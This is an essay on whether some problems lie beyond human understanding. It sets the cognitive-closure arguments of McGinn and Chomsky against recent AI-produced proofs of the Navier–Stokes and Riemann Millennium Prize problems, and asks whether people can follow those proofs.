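Some thinkers argue that people will never solve certain problems. In 1989 the philosopher Colin McGinn wrote that a mind is cognitively closed to something if its ways of forming concepts can't lead it to grasp that thing. Monkeys, for instance, are closed to electrons. McGinn thinks people are closed to whatever in the brain produces consciousness. We observe experiences only by looking inward and neurons only by examining a brain, so we never observe the link between them. He doesn't think we can infer this link either, because explaining what we observe in a brain only requires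 more physical properties of the same sort.

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes problems, which we may be able to solve, from mysteries, which are beyond our abilities. His example is a rat that can learn many mazes, but not one in which it has to turn at every prime-numbered junction. More time or more rats would not help, because rats have no concept of a prime. He argues that our abilities and our limits have the same source. Children learn to speak from limited evidence because they are born ready to learn certain kinds of grammar, and this should make other kinds harder for them to learn. By the same reasoning, whatever enables us to do science should have limits too.

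The idea that some problems need a better kind of mind is plausible for things that people learn quickly and without effort, such as a first language. It is less convincing for science, where people can write down a rule that feels unnatural and follow it anyway. Students learn to use quantum mechanics, for example, though hardly anyone finds it intuitive.

McGinn's argument assumes that we can't form concepts very different from those we get by observing the world or ourselves. Physicists already use concepts that seem very different, such as curved space-time. Lack of progress is also weak evidence of closure, since a problem we can't solve can look the same as one we haven't solved yet. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte said that nobody would ever find out what the stars were made of. About 25 years later, Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen showed how to identify the elements in the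 Sun from dark lines in its light.

Deutsch replies more generally that no problem is closed to a species that can compute and explain anything. But this assumes that people can explain anything, which McGinn and Chomsky dispute. In 1995 the philosopher Daniel Dennett replied that a monkey isn't baffled by electrons, because it can't understand questions about them, whereas people do understand questions about consciousness. This is a reasonable objection to comparing us with monkeys, but people can understand a question without being able to answer it. And if there are questions we can't understand, we wouldn't know what they are, so our failure to think of any is no evidence that none exist.

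If McGinn is right, a mind that could explain consciousness would differ from ours in kind, because adding more people would not add new ways of forming concepts. But this applies only to what people can work out themselves. They might still build a machine that could explain consciousness, though they might be unable to follow the explanation.

### Mistakes that everyone can see

A group may be able to have a thought that is too big for one person. DRMacIver argues in *How to build a superintelligence* that groups of people already are superintelligences, because they reason and can do far more than individuals. According to the essay, people have been able to build such groups for about 100,000 years but rarely design them deliberately. One exception was an experiment by Nigel Cross in which people played a computer that helps designers. This worked much better when the "computer" proposed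 ideas and the designers criticised them than the other way round.

Thomas DeWitt makes a similar case in *The other superintelligence*. He can't think of a reasonable definition of an intelligent agent that would exclude a human collective. Countries have complex goals that no citizen knows in full, and no individual can stop them. DeWitt says a country is more intelligent than any individual because it is made up of many individuals. That doesn't follow, since many groups do worse than their best member, and thirty copies of a language model can be barely more accurate than one. Power doesn't prove intelligence either, since an avalanche can overpower people without being intelligent.

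The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky answers that organisations keep making mistakes that their own members can see. A comment on AI Impacts' article about human groups explains the argument in terms of instrumental efficiency. A solver is efficient relative to you if you can't find a better way to achieve its goals than the one it chose. Even a grandmaster should think of a modern chess program this way, and conclude that a surprising move is good, not a blunder.

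Nobody trusts companies this much. We can't confidently dismiss a claim that a company could make 10% more money by doing things differently. Share prices often rise as soon as a company fires a chief executive or drops a policy that investors had long considered a mistake. Such mistakes last for years because investors have no way to profit from correcting them.

Hindsight can make this argument look stronger than it is. In a company of ten thousand people, somebody objects to almost every decision, so somebody will have been right about the bad ones. The share prices are better evidence, because they reflect the views of investors in general rather than those of a few lucky critics. A reply to the comment points out that efficiency is relative. A company may be inefficient compared with a market, which combines the judgement of many more people, and still outperform most individuals.

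Yudkowsky's test is also stricter than the substitution test. An aircraft manufacturer can build something that no employee could build in a lifetime, even if its canteen loses money for reasons that every employee can explain. But visible mistakes are a good reason not to think of an organisation as a better mind, because somebody in it already knows how to avoid them and the organisation fails to use that knowledge. A better mind would have ideas that had not occurred to anyone.

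A large enough group of ordinary minds can replace a better one if the problem divides into steps that each of them can take, as the million-move disc puzzle does, but not if one step requires a thought that none of them could have. Mathematics is a good place to look for such steps, because a computer can check a proof even if nobody understands it.

### Two Millennium Prize problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven problems, and by the summer of 2026 it had recognised only one as solved. AI systems then produced proofs for two more within three months.

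One problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a flow that starts smooth must stay smooth under these equations. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, presents a proof that the motion can break down. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that some 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours and wrote about 130 billion tokens, at an estimated cost of $6 million to $10 million. The programmer Simon Willison quotes OpenAI's figure of 2.7 million messages sent by the agents, or about three per agent per hour.

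OpenAI also published a version of the proof in Lean. Because the code compiled, mathematicians generally believe the proof is correct, but several told NPR that the 166-page write-up was nearly unreadable. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, said it had been very difficult to get any human understanding from it.

On 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a stronger result, in which the motion breaks down without any outside force. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, their proof depends on a numerical certificate they had not yet released, and nobody outside the team had reported checking it.

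On the same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all the points where a certain function equals zero, apart from a known set, lie on a single line. If he was right, the number of primes below any large number is very close to the standard estimate. Below 10<sup>20</sup>, the estimate is off by at most about 18 billion primes out of 2.2 billion billion.

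The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more than people had ever written in the language. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the accepted statement of the hypothesis, and several separately written programs had checked the proof. Two of these programs come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof if the usual axioms of set theory are sound.

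On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, published a version with about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that it also passed every check, including those by six independent or partly independent checking programs.

By early December, people still didn't fully understand the proof. Rubinstein's 265-page draft explanation rests on thirteen statements that it doesn't prove. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation but leaves one essential bound unproved. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes write-ups of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, prepared with much help from AI, that no independent mathematician had fully reviewed. The Clay Institute had not decided whether to award the prize, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted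 Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The institute's rules first require publication, at least two years of scrutiny and broad acceptance, as TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem* explains.

### Following a proof and finding one

By the substitution test, the machines were only faster if people would have found these proofs with more time. People's ability to follow the proofs afterwards doesn't show this, because following a proof is usually much easier than finding it. Most people can follow in a few minutes Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, but few of them would have thought of it.

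If people can follow a machine's proof, the ideas in it are not closed to us in McGinn's sense. In that case, the machine was better at finding an idea that human minds can grasp.

The length of the first Riemann proof was a poor guide to whether people could understand it. At one minute a line, one person would need about 142 working years to read it, but less than eight months to read the short version. Alpöge wrote that the code "is full of garbage", and he expects most of the argument to turn out to be unnecessary. But someone could check every line without understanding why the proof works. The number theorist Frank Calegari, quoted in Hindustan Times, wrote that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things".

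The Navier–Stokes result looks like a difference of degree. The mathematician Martin Hairer told NPR that everyone expected this to be the next Millennium problem solved. A large profession could also have done the same amount of work. Someone writing one token a second for 2,000 hours a year would need about 18,000 years, or 450 careers of 40 years, to write 130 billion tokens. This comparison assumes that people's work would have been as useful as the agents', which nobody knows. Buckmaster and Alpöge were also using AI, so their progress doesn't show how close mathematicians were without it.

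The Riemann hypothesis is harder to judge. A system that tries many open problems may solve only the few that suit it, as GPT-6 Astra solved two of 68 in the FrontierMath Erdős test. Yudkowsky, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), argues that selection no longer works as an explanation, because people had named the Riemann hypothesis decades in advance as a sign of dangerously advanced AI. That is a good answer to the worry about selection, but it doesn't show that people would never have found a proof. They had been trying for 167 years, and they took more than 350 to prove Fermat's last theorem.

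Claude didn't work alone either. Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler case he already understood. He says Claude then "far outpaced" him, supplying important steps he can't yet fully explain. His account doesn't settle whether Claude would have found the approach without him, or whether he could have found those steps with more time.

Calegari defends Alpöge by borrowing the mathematician Daniel Litt's image of a library that contains every possible book. In this image, Alpöge found the book containing the proof and took it off the shelf. Nobody could have found it by opening books at random, so finding it took very good judgement, some of it Claude's.

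We can no longer run the most direct test, which would be to leave mathematicians without AI to work on the hypothesis for another few centuries, because they now have the proof. But we can still measure how long people take to understand it. If someone proves Rubinstein's thirteen statements and graduate students can learn the whole argument in a year or two, it was within human ability and we had missed it. If the best mathematicians still can't see why it works after decades of simplification and help from AI, that would be some evidence that parts of mathematics are beyond human ability.
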